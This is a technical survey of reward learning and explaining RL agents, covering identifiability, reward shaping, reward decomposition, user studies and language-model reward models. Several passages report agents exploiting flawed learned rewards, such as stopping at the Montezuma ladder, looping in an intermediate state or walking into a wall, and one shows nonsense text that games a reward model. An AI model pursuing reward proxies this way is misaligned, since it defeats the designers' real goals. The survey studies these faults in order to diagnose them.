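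The choice matters more when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose building work lengthens the courier robot's dry route to 12 steps, which lowers its return to −2. The wet route returns 7 minus the penalty, so the robot should take the wet route if the penalty is below 9 and the dry route if it is above 9. The robot's old behaviour is consistent with penalties both below and above 9.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the output that limits the worst-case loss, and calculating how large that loss could be, so that a designer knows whether the data are good enough for the purpose. When the output is a reward function, their robust choice may not fit the data. It could then be a sensible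 reward for training a new agent but fail to explain the behaviour it was learned from.

In a second paper, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, aim for good results on average instead. Since expected returns are linear in the reward, the policy that does best on average is the one that is optimal for the average reward, or *centroid*. But the set has no outer limit, so the designer has to impose one before averaging. For the courier, this limit decides everything. If all penalties from 4 to 10 count equally, their average is 7 and the robot should get wet. If the range goes up to 20, the average is 12 and the robot should take the detour. (Guarding against the worst case gives the same two answers.)

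Lazzati and Metelli found that a seemingly neutral limit, such as counting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, can favour some policies over others before there is any data. They chose their limits to give every policy the same weight. This removes one bias, but an average over the set still isn't evidence about the particular courier someone watched.

More evidence can shrink the set. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. Kim and colleagues use several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far its return falls short of the best. Suppose a second, careless courier takes the wet route, and its manager knows that its return falls at most 2 short of the best. The penalty can then be at most 6. The flawless courier could only ever give the lower limit of 4, so together they give a range of 4 to 6. The method depends on the declared limits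 being correct. If the manager had wrongly declared a limit of 1, the range would stop at 5 and exclude the true penalty.

It can also be unclear whether behaviour reflects the agent's reward or its circumstances. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when the data leave out part of the state, a learned reward can include the effects of the agent's beliefs and constraints. For example, if the data don't record that a corridor is locked after five, the learned reward for using that corridor may be lower in the evening.

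### Finding a simpler version of the same reward

A feature in a learned reward might matter to people, or it might only contribute to a difference in potential between successive states, which doesn't change the optimal behaviour. Jenner and Gleave reasoned that if many versions of a reward are equivalent, a reader may as well look at the simplest.

The method adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the learned reward and adjusts $\Phi$ by gradient descent to make the result as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity favours sparse rewards, whose average size over a sample of transitions is low. Another favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next. The method needs only the learned reward's outputs, so it works on any kind of network. A reader can then apply heat maps or test cases to the simplified reward.

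Jenner and Gleave first tried the method on a 10-by-10 gridworld with a reward of 1 at the goal. They added shaping to this reward, using potentials based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. The method recovered something close to the original reward each time. It also recovered a reward that isn't particularly sparse, one for following a diagonal path.

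Rewards learned in the same gridworlds from synthetic demonstrations or preferences stayed noisy. The goal tended to stand out a little more than before in the preference-based rewards, but they were still hard to understand. Jenner and Gleave took this as a sign that the algorithms had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward.

They were more definite about mountain car, a standard task where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. Their method made the learned rewards much simpler but left some noise. It left no noise when they ran it on shaped copies of the true reward, so they concluded that the remaining noise probably came from errors in the learned reward. This is a useful by-product because it separates the harmless part of a confusing reward from the part worth investigating, though it doesn't show whether the errors would make an agent behave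 badly.

Jenner and Gleave point out that potential shaping preserves the best policy but can make that policy easier or harder to learn. An agent trained on the simplified reward might therefore behave differently from the agent being explained.

Simplicity also doesn't determine which feature a number belongs to. If we consider only the ten steps of the courier's two routes, suitable potentials can give every step of the dry route a reward of 0 and leave a single −2 on the wet route, which is the difference between the two returns. No equivalent reward has a smaller total size over these steps. But the −2 can fall on the water, on the step before it or on the step after it, and all three versions are equally sparse. A reader would find a penalty for water only in the first version, and would not find the bonus for delivery in any of them.

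The three versions stop being equivalent once someone moves the puddle, because a penalty on water moves with the puddle while a penalty on the corridor's entrance stays where it was.

### Means that a reward records as ends

Potential shaping is harmless because the agent loses the extra reward it got for entering a state when it leaves that state. A reward function that rewards the agent for reaching a useful intermediate state, but doesn't take that reward away when the agent leaves, has the same fault as the bicycle's reward function. Common reward learning methods can produce such functions because people judge a clip partly by what seems likely to happen next.

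*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure in a grid. The standard model assumes that people add up the rewards within a clip, so they should have no preference between any two clips that start in the same place and don't reach the treasure. But people would prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer. To fit that preference, the algorithm has to put rewards on squares near the treasure, even though nobody wants the robot there for its own sake.

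Van Roy attributes a failure in a 2017 experiment to this mechanism. Researchers learned a reward from people's comparisons of clips from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent trained on this reward stopped at the top of the ladder.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse the problem mathematically. They assume that a person scores a clip by

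$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $V(s_T)$ is the value of the final state, meaning the further reward the person expects from there, relative to the long-run average. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state, and an algorithm that ignores the last term fits a reward for each state. With unlimited data that connect all the states, the learned reward equals $V$ plus a constant. It has then recorded how promising each state is and nothing else. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

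Such a reward does not always guide the agent along the path a person would take. Marklund and colleagues show this with an example that has three states. The agent waits in a common state, with a reward of 0, until it gets the chance to move to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which has a large reward and leads straight back to the common state.

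Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the chance comes once in 100 steps on average. An agent that always moves on completes a round in about 102 steps, so its true average reward is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step. Now change the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 1, which is still only a twentieth of the goal's reward. Staying there earns 1 per step, while moving on earns about 0.21, so the agent stays forever. Its true average reward is then −1 per step, the worst any policy can achieve.

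This environment is so sensitive because the agent can't return to the goal often but can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for this example, though they expect the problem in more complex environments with the same two features. The ladder has the second feature, since nothing forces the player off the top.

In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed including the value of the final state in the model of people's choices and learning the reward and the value together. The later paper warns that separating them perfectly may be too difficult, and in the three-state example even a slight mixture of the two causes the failure.

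A reader can test a suspicious bonus by adding up the learned rewards around a loop of states. Without discounting, potential shaping adds 0 to the total for any loop. If the total is positive, the agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the loop, as the bicycle agent did.

The test is about the agent and doesn't show what people want. Marklund and colleagues describe a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, although she may dislike the taste. An assistant that has learned a reward for vegetables will cook her more of them, even though she might have preferred a healthier ice cream.

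### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two reward functions output by output would count differences that don't affect behaviour as errors. *Quantifying Differences In Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a measure that avoids this, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC first converts each reward function into a standard version, which is the same for all reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. It then removes differences of scale by calculating the correlation between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions. The resulting distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for a reward and its exact opposite.

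EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, so using it to judge a learned reward requires a correct one for comparison. Researchers have one when they test a method on a task whose reward they wrote themselves, but as Jenner and Gleave point out, reward learning is most useful when nobody has one. EPIC can then still group similar learned rewards, but rewards in the same group can all be wrong. For example, five networks trained on the same comparisons from *Montezuma's Revenge* could be very close to each other and all mistakenly reward standing at the top of the ladder.

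## How does a reward function explain a single choice?

A reward function doesn't show by itself why the courier robot turned into the dry corridor, even with every bonus that doesn't affect behaviour removed. The robot's action values, 3 for the dry corridor and 1 for the wet one, show how strongly it prefers the dry corridor, but not what it gains or gives up by taking it.

*Reward decomposition* keeps this information. A designer splits the reward into named components, the agent learns a separate action value for each, and it chooses the action with the highest total. Anyone who wants to know why the agent preferred one action to another can then compare the two actions' values for each component.

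### One action value for each kind of reward

Suppose the reward function is a sum of components $c$:

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_c R_c(s,a,s').$$

A return is a sum of rewards, so we can regroup it by component, and the same goes for the action value:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from rewards of type $c$ alone, if the agent takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The courier's reward has three components:

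| Component | Dry corridor | Wet corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Steps | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Wet floor | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | +2 |

The last column, without its total, is a *difference explanation*. For two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ it lists

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

for every component, usually as a bar chart. The robot accepts a loss of 4 in steps to save 6 on the wet floor. The delivery bonus is the largest number in the reward function, but it drops out because the parcel arrives either way.

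Reward decomposition is older than its use for explanation. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of several subagents, each with its own reward function. The subagents send their action values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. Van Seijen and colleagues used a similar design in 2017 to speed up learning. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) notes that a component such as dying in Pac-Man depends on only some features of the game, so its action values are easier to learn than the total.

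In 2018, Erwig, Fern and colleagues used the method to explain an agent's choices in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Their agent has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random, more often in some places than in others. The reward has nine components, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state the agent moved right, and the researchers compared this with moving up. Four components favoured moving up, by 0.20 in total. The three largest differences in favour of moving right added up to 0.22, so these three alone outweighed the four that favoured moving up.

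### Cutting the explanation down

A chart of nine bars takes some effort to read, and some rewards would need more bars. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward is the sum of more than ten quantities. Both groups therefore looked for the shortest list of reasons that still justifies the choice, which they call the *minimal sufficient explanation*.

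To find it, first add up everything that speaks against the chosen action:

$$d = \sum_{c\,:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|.$$

The explanation is then the smallest set of gains whose sum is greater than $d$. Adding gains from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds $d$ always produces such a set.

Suppose a busier courier robot chooses between two corridors. The one it takes is better by 4 for deliveries, by 3 for battery charge and by 1 for noise, but worse by 5 for lost time and by 1 for wet floors. The gain in deliveries alone doesn't outweigh the total loss of 6, but deliveries and battery charge together come to 7, so these two are the minimal sufficient explanation. Noise also favours the chosen corridor, but the robot would have preferred that corridor even without the noise advantage.

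Juozapaitis and colleagues added a second half to the explanation to show why both gains are needed. Without its smallest gain, the set adds up to 4. The second half is the smallest set of losses that adds up to more than that, and here the 5 for lost time is enough. The full explanation, that deliveries and battery charge outweigh the lost time, has three items instead of five. For the original courier, the explanation has two items, the wet floor and the steps. If an action is better in some components and worse in none, both halves are empty because there is no trade-off to explain.

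How much shorter the list gets depends on the task. In the fruit world, a minimal sufficient explanation could contain from zero to eight components. Erwig and colleagues computed it for all pairs of actions under an optimal policy and found that a single component was enough in the vast majority of cases. A related definition from 2009 gave longer lists because each list had to be enough to prove that the chosen action beat every alternative at once, even under worst-case assumptions about the reasons left out.

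Both short and long explanations group future rewards by type rather than by cause. In the fruit world, each fruit is worth 2, while a lightning strike subtracts 1 and ends the game. An agent that is struck also loses all the fruit it would have collected afterwards, and that loss appears in the fruit bars. Someone who sees a short bar for lightning and long bars for fruit might conclude that lightning hardly mattered, even though the agent was avoiding lightning so it could keep collecting fruit.

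### Which policy do the bars describe?

An action value presupposes some policy for the steps that follow, and the components only fit together if they all presuppose the same one. The usual learning algorithms adjust each component after every step by

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $r_c$ is the reward of type $c$ that the agent just received. They differ in the next action $a'$ that they plug in:

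| Algorithm | Next action $a'$ | What $Q_c$ estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture (HRA), from van Seijen and colleagues | the best one for component $c$ alone | the most the agent could get of this type if it pursued nothing else |
| SARSA, which Russell and Zimdars used | the one the agent actually took, random experiments included | what it gets of this type while it is still exploring |
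| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), from Juozapaitis and colleagues | the one with the highest total | what it gets of this type when it pursues the total |

Russell and Zimdars already knew that letting each component learn for itself leads to worse behaviour overall. Juozapaitis and colleagues studied how it affects explanations in Cliffworld, a small grid with penalties for cliffs and a monster, gold bars worth 10, and a treasure worth 15 that ends the episode. An agent trained with HRA reached the square directly below the treasure, then kept moving right into the wall until time ran out.

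The total action values only confirmed that the agent preferred walking into the wall, but the components showed why. The treasure bars were about right, but every action that didn't end the episode had an extra bar for gold. The gold component's value was correct for an agent that would now go back for the gold among the cliffs, and the treasure component's value was correct for one that would take the treasure, but the total counted both. Moving up to the treasure would have ended the episode and given up the gold, so walking into the wall always had the higher total, and the agent never collected either.

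These bars correctly explain why the agent walked into the wall, even though its forecast of the reward was wrong. An agent that chooses by adding up its component values uses exactly the numbers in the chart, so the reader doesn't have to guess how the numbers lead to the choice, as one would with a heat map. But the numbers are the agent's forecast, including any errors, and the chart doesn't show where that forecast came from. If the courier's network misclassifies a shadow as a puddle, the chart will show a penalty for wet floor, just as it would for a real puddle.

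Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component of drQ's values converges to the true expected return for its reward type under the optimal policy, provided the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action often enough. There is no such proof for neural networks, but in Cliffworld the neural versions of drQ and SARSA ended up very close to the exact values, while HRA stayed far off.

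Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) write in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* that the values of single components have no meaning of their own, such as an expected return, and only become meaningful once added up. They are right that a component's value isn't the highest return the agent could get from that component, because the update follows the action with the highest total. Their own algorithm also transforms the values in ways that the drQ proof doesn't cover. But without such transformations, the proof shows that each value is how much of that kind of reward the agent can expect while it pursues all of them, which is what an explanation needs.

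Ties are an exception. If the penalty for the wet floor were 4, both of the courier's routes would return 3, but one total would consist of 10 and −7 and the other of 10, −3 and −4. The bars at any earlier square would then depend on which route the robot settled on.

### Who names the components?

The designer usually splits the reward into components, and this often takes little extra work because anyone who writes a reward function has to think about the separate things it should reward. Some learned reward functions also split naturally. In a reward tree, each leaf can be a component, named by the rule that leads to it. Its action value is the leaf's reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of steps the agent will spend there. Bewley and Lecue similarly broke down the returns of finished RoboCar episodes by leaf. A reward that is a weighted sum of named features splits just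 as easily, but one that a neural network computes from camera images does not.

An algorithm could look for a split by itself, but it needs a standard for a good one, because any reward can be split in endless useless ways. For example, two components could each get half of every reward, or one could get everything and the other nothing. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, propose that an agent pursuing one component should collect a lot of that component and little of the others. They train a network to divide up each reward to maximise the first quantity minus the second.

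On a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in each corner, the results look sensible. With two components, the network split the rewards between two halves of the grid, and with four it gave each corner its own component. But training was unstable. One run put all four corners in the same component, and another run put three of them together. Grimm and Singh could recognise these failures by their low scores, and in their experiments they trained four decompositions and kept the best.

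The components this produces have no names, so a person has to look at where each one gives reward and name it. The standard also suits some rewards better than others. The courier can't deliver a parcel without being penalized for steps, so splitting the reward into delivery and steps would count as poor, even though someone asking about the detour wants to hear about those two things.

Language models can name the parts of a reward function. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about a trained agent in ordinary language. When someone asks what the agent expects from an action, one language model reads the Python code of the reward function, identifies its parts and rewrites the function so that it returns each part separately. Another model checks the new code. In their test, the agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water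 tanks, and must keep the two lower tanks at set levels. Its reward consists of a penalty for the error in each of these two tanks and a small penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps. The explanation for one moment in the run showed that the agent first reduced the error in the second tank and only later the errors in both.

A designer can check such a rewrite by running both versions on the same transitions and confirming that the parts add up to the original reward. This check wouldn't catch a part with a misleading name.

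TalkToAgent also calculates its bars differently. The agent chooses with a policy network, and the system runs the agent forward in a simulator and adds up the rewards of each type instead of using the agent's own estimates. With a good simulator, this may predict future rewards better than the agent's forecast would, and the agent needs no retraining. But the policy network never used these numbers. If the agent had walked into a wall because it mistakenly expected gold, the simulator would have correctly shown that no gold was coming, but the reader wouldn't have learned why the agent hit the wall. Kim and colleagues tested how well the system matched 90 questions to the right kind of explanation (97.5% with the best model and some worked examples) but judged the explanations themselves only qualitatively.

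### What people learn about an agent's priorities

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course on AI, but 97 of the participants had played at least ten hours of strategy games.

The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent made 14 decisions, each time attacking an object in one of four quadrants of a map. The agent gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies suffered damage. Its reward had six components. Participants first predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group got no further explanation. Another saw saliency maps, which they were told to think of as where the AI's eyeballs fall. A third saw bars showing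 the score the agent expected from each action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end everyone described in their own words how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a list of four basic concepts worth 25% each, such as that the agent maximises its score, with small additions for finer points and small deductions for mistakes. They compared the scores by analysis of variance, where a larger $F$ means that the groups differ more in relation to the spread within them:

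| Comparison | $F$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who didn't | 6.45 | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw maps against everyone who didn't | 3.00 | 0.086 |

The bars helped people describe the agent, but the evidence for the maps is weaker. Neither explanation by itself gave a significant improvement over no explanation, so the bars' effect shows only when the two groups that saw them are pooled. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen bars, as had 9 of the 13 who wrote that it was looking ahead to future scores. People who had seen maps were more likely to notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die.

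Septon and colleagues asked the narrower question of which of two reward components an agent prioritised. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated motorway, with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. They trained three more to play Pac-Man, with different weights on normal pills, power pills, ghosts and dying. After screening, the motorway study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159. For each pair of reward components, participants said whether the agent prioritised one, and which, or was indifferent between them.

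Some participants saw short videos of the agent, and others saw still pictures of single moments with reward bars. The researchers chose the moments either at random or with a method called HIGHLIGHTS, which picks states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the agent's expected return. In both studies, the groups with bars got significantly more answers right than the groups without them ($p$ between 0.014 and 0.018 for the motorway and below 0.001 for Pac-Man), even though a still picture shows less of the agent's behaviour than a video. Choosing moments with HIGHLIGHTS helped on its own only in Pac-Man.

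Some priorities were close, and there people struggled. One motorway agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pac-Man agent had only slightly higher values for ghosts than for normal pills. These are the shares who got the order right:

| Agent | Random moments | Important moments | Random moments with bars | Important moments with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway: speed before lane changes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
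| Pac-Man: ghosts before normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

Guessing at random among three answers would be right a third of the time. In the motorway task, people beat that rate only when they saw the bars. In the Pac-Man task, nobody beat it, with or without the bars.

The Pac-Man results, at least, make reward bars look slightly better than they should. An agent's priorities in Pac-Man don't depend on its reward values alone, because an item with a low reward can matter most if there is enough of it. Septon and colleagues therefore determined each agent's preferences by watching its games and examining its action values. Reward bars show action values, so participants who saw them had part of the evidence that the researchers had used to decide the right answers. Septon and colleagues concede that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. They had also trained the agents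 with HRA, the method that misled the agent in Cliffworld. The bars still showed the values that the agents acted on, but those values did not necessarily match the rewards that the agents went on to collect.

A test with an independent right answer is in Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents on Ms. Pac-Man with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for staying alive, and for losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people then saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and picked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

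| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Nearly all of the reward forecast's modest apparent success came from one goal. People recognised the agent 50.5% of the time when its goal was to lose a life, probably because only that agent predicted negative rewards. For the other three goals, they did little better than chance.

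This forecast split the reward by time, not by component, so it showed when rewards would come and how large they would be, but not what they were for. A bar labelled "dots" would have told people the answer. Reward bars are not flawed for doing this, since labels are meant to tell people what a reward is for. But it suggests that much of what people learned in Septon's studies came from the component names, and that an unlabelled split like Grimm and Singh's shouldn't be expected to do as well.

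People's own impressions, which some earlier studies relied on, are a poor guide to how well an explanation works. In Septon's studies, bars made people more accurate than videos did, but no more confident or satisfied. Towers and colleagues found that people who were very confident about the sentence describing the next action were right 20.8% of the time, less often than everyone else who saw it. Confidence rose roughly in line with accuracy only for the training videos.

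### Predicting the next move

In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, knowing what an agent was rewarded for did not reliably help people predict what it would do. Their accuracy varied widely between decisions, no explanation was best for every decision, and no group improved with practice.

At four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people given no explanation predicted correctly, so there was little room for improvement. At two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, and every group did worse than guessing. Nobody in the group that saw only the bars predicted the first of these correctly. The agent's own health mattered there, which people could see in the saliency maps but not in the bars.

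The bars seem to have helped people predict one decision, in which the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of an enemy tank near one of its allies. Most people expected it to attack the tank. Of the 19 who predicted the attack on the fort, 13 had seen bars, and one of those 13 explained that destroying a fort was worth more points.

At three decisions, people who had both kinds of explanation did worst and people who had neither did best. At one of these, the winning method was just to pick the enemy with the lowest health. Participants with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen, and some complained that they couldn't work out what mattered. The extra time they took was more than the sum of the extra times for each explanation alone, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A minimal sufficient explanation might have reduced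 some of these problems, but none of these studies showed people one.

Bars were unsurprisingly weak at helping participants predict the agent's choices, because participants had to predict each decision before seeing its bars and could use only the bars from earlier decisions. Those earlier bars showed how the agent weighed a fort against a tank in a different position, at a different level of health. To predict the next choice, participants would have had to work out how the forecast changes with the situation, but a bar chart shows only the resulting values. If they had seen the current bars, prediction would have been trivial, because the agent takes the action with the highest total.

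### Finding faults

Anderson's agent had an unplanned fault that the researchers called paranoia. After training, it seemed never to attack an ally unless it had no other option, yet its bars showed large expected penalties for damage to allies, often even for attacks on enemies.

The cause was SARSA, which learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including its random actions. The agent acted at random part of the time, one time in ten by the end of training, and some of its random attacks hit allies. These attacks stopped when training ended, but the action values still included them. Similarly, the action values of a courier trained this way would include occasional stumbles into the water whenever it walked beside a puddle, so it might take a detour round a floor it could cross without getting wet.

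The error affected the agent's choices as well as the chart. The longer the agent expected to live, the more damage to its allies it expected to cause, so a longer life lowered the reward it expected. The participant with the best score worked this out, writing that by the third decision the agent put a positive value on its own destruction and so attacked the largest base to take the most damage.

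Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed the unfounded fear, and all 8 had seen reward bars. Participants without the bars could not easily have noticed it, because the agent's behaviour towards its allies looked fine. But if the four groups were about equal in size, only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars noticed the fear. Nobody had asked them to look for faults, so the result may understate how well people can spot faults when they know there could be some.

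People who know how the agent works do better. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried their own charts on Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. The reward has components for crashing, landing safely and fuel, plus bonuses meant to guide learning, for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The agents trained with drQ and SARSA landed safely, so nothing in their behaviour looked wrong. But when the researchers compared firing the main engine close to the ground with doing nothing, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of speed and distance to the pad. The penalty for crashing hardly counted then or at most other moments. This surprised the researchers, who thought a designer should know about it because safe landings were the real aim and the bonuses were only a means to it.

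Exact potential shaping, with a potential of 0 at the end of an episode, shifts all action values in a state by the same amount, so its bar in a difference explanation should have a length of 0. Long bars for a guiding bonus therefore mean either that the bonus isn't this harmless kind of shaping or that the network has learned its value wrongly. A designer can check for long bars without knowing anything else about the task.

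The agent trained with HRA appeared to crash on purpose. Its bar charts showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine because it expected to save fuel and avoid the penalties for speed and tilt. The same charts also contained large positive values for components that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these values to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam had pushed some of them slightly above 0, and the error grew because each update builds on earlier estimates. Anyone who knows that a component can only be negative can spot this error in a bar chart, but not in the total, which combines gains and losses.

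## What does a reward model explain about a language model trained on it?

A chatbot is also an agent with a learned reward function. Its developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, and train it further so that people like its answers better. The reward for this training comes from a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model too, by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs the score. They then fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry model.

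In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models deserve study in their own right. These models encode human values more directly than anything else in the training process, yet developers mostly treat them as disposable, and until recently few were public.

The reward model scores a complete answer, so each episode has a single reward and discounting is not an issue. But unlike a courier robot that starts untrained, a language model has strong behavioural tendencies before it receives any reward.

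### Old habits and new rewards

If developers trained a language model only for a high score, it would drift towards whatever text scores highest, however odd. Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for such text. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", they found an answer ending "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" that one reward model scored at 9.68.

Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the model in training, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer, training tries to maximise

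$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

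Real training only approximates the best solution, but the best solution has a simple form, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use as a starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To show that this is the best solution, we take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is 0, which happens when $\pi = \pi^*$.

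Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The starting model gives the worse one 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the worse one 0 and the better one 2.

| | Worse answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 2 |
| Probability before training | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After training with $\beta = 1$ | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| After training with $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.14 | 0.86 |

With $\beta = 1$, the better answer's 0.1 becomes $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$, which is still less than the worse answer's 0.9. Dividing both by their sum of 1.64 gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is $e^4$, or about 55, and the better answer is much more likely than the worse one.

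Training hasn't failed in the first case. A model that always gave the better answer would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, for a total of −0.3. The total is 0.49 for the mixture of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.2 for the untrained model.

Someone who knew only the reward function would expect the better answer in both cases. The logarithm of the odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ shows what is missing:

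$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(b\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}.$$

The first term on the right comes from the starting model and the second from the reward. A reward model can therefore explain how training changed a language model's behaviour, but explaining the behaviour itself also requires the starting model.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter. When Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models the same question, one model's average score was −30.4 and another's was 16.6, and neither number means anything by itself. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the size of the differences. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for looking inside reward models, reports average differences between paired answers of 4 to 10 points for one reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for another. With $\beta$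 at 0.1, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, while a difference of 4 multiplies them by more than $10^{17}$.

A high score also doesn't make a rare answer common. One of the reward models scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "sonder" at 4.22 as answers to what the greatest thing ever is. (A writer coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.) If the starting model were a million times as likely to answer "LOVE" as "sonder", training with $\beta = 1$ would raise that ratio to 1.4 million, and a user would almost never see "sonder".

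Training can also change a language model in ways the reward model doesn't directly reward. Suppose the reward model scores only correctness, but the starting model's correct answers happen to be longer than its wrong ones. Training then makes answers longer on average, even though the reward model doesn't score length. So longer answers after training don't by themselves confirm that the reward model favours length. A convincing test is to change one part of the reward, keep the rest fixed, and compare the resulting language models.

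### Scores with named parts

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that first scores an answer on 19 named objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. The ratings for these objectives come from eight datasets. A separate gating network uses only the prompt to set a weight for each objective, so safety can count heavily for a question about explosives and hardly at all for a maths problem. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

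Most of the objectives turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts some of the verbosity score from each of them:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big].$$

Suppose two answers get 0.6 and 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.2 and 0.8 for verbosity. Subtracting $\lambda = 0.3$ times the verbosity score changes the helpfulness scores to 0.54 and 0.46, so the longer answer now scores lower. ArmoRM's developers chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the correlation with verbosity zero on one reference dataset. Some of the bias could remain on other kinds of prompt.

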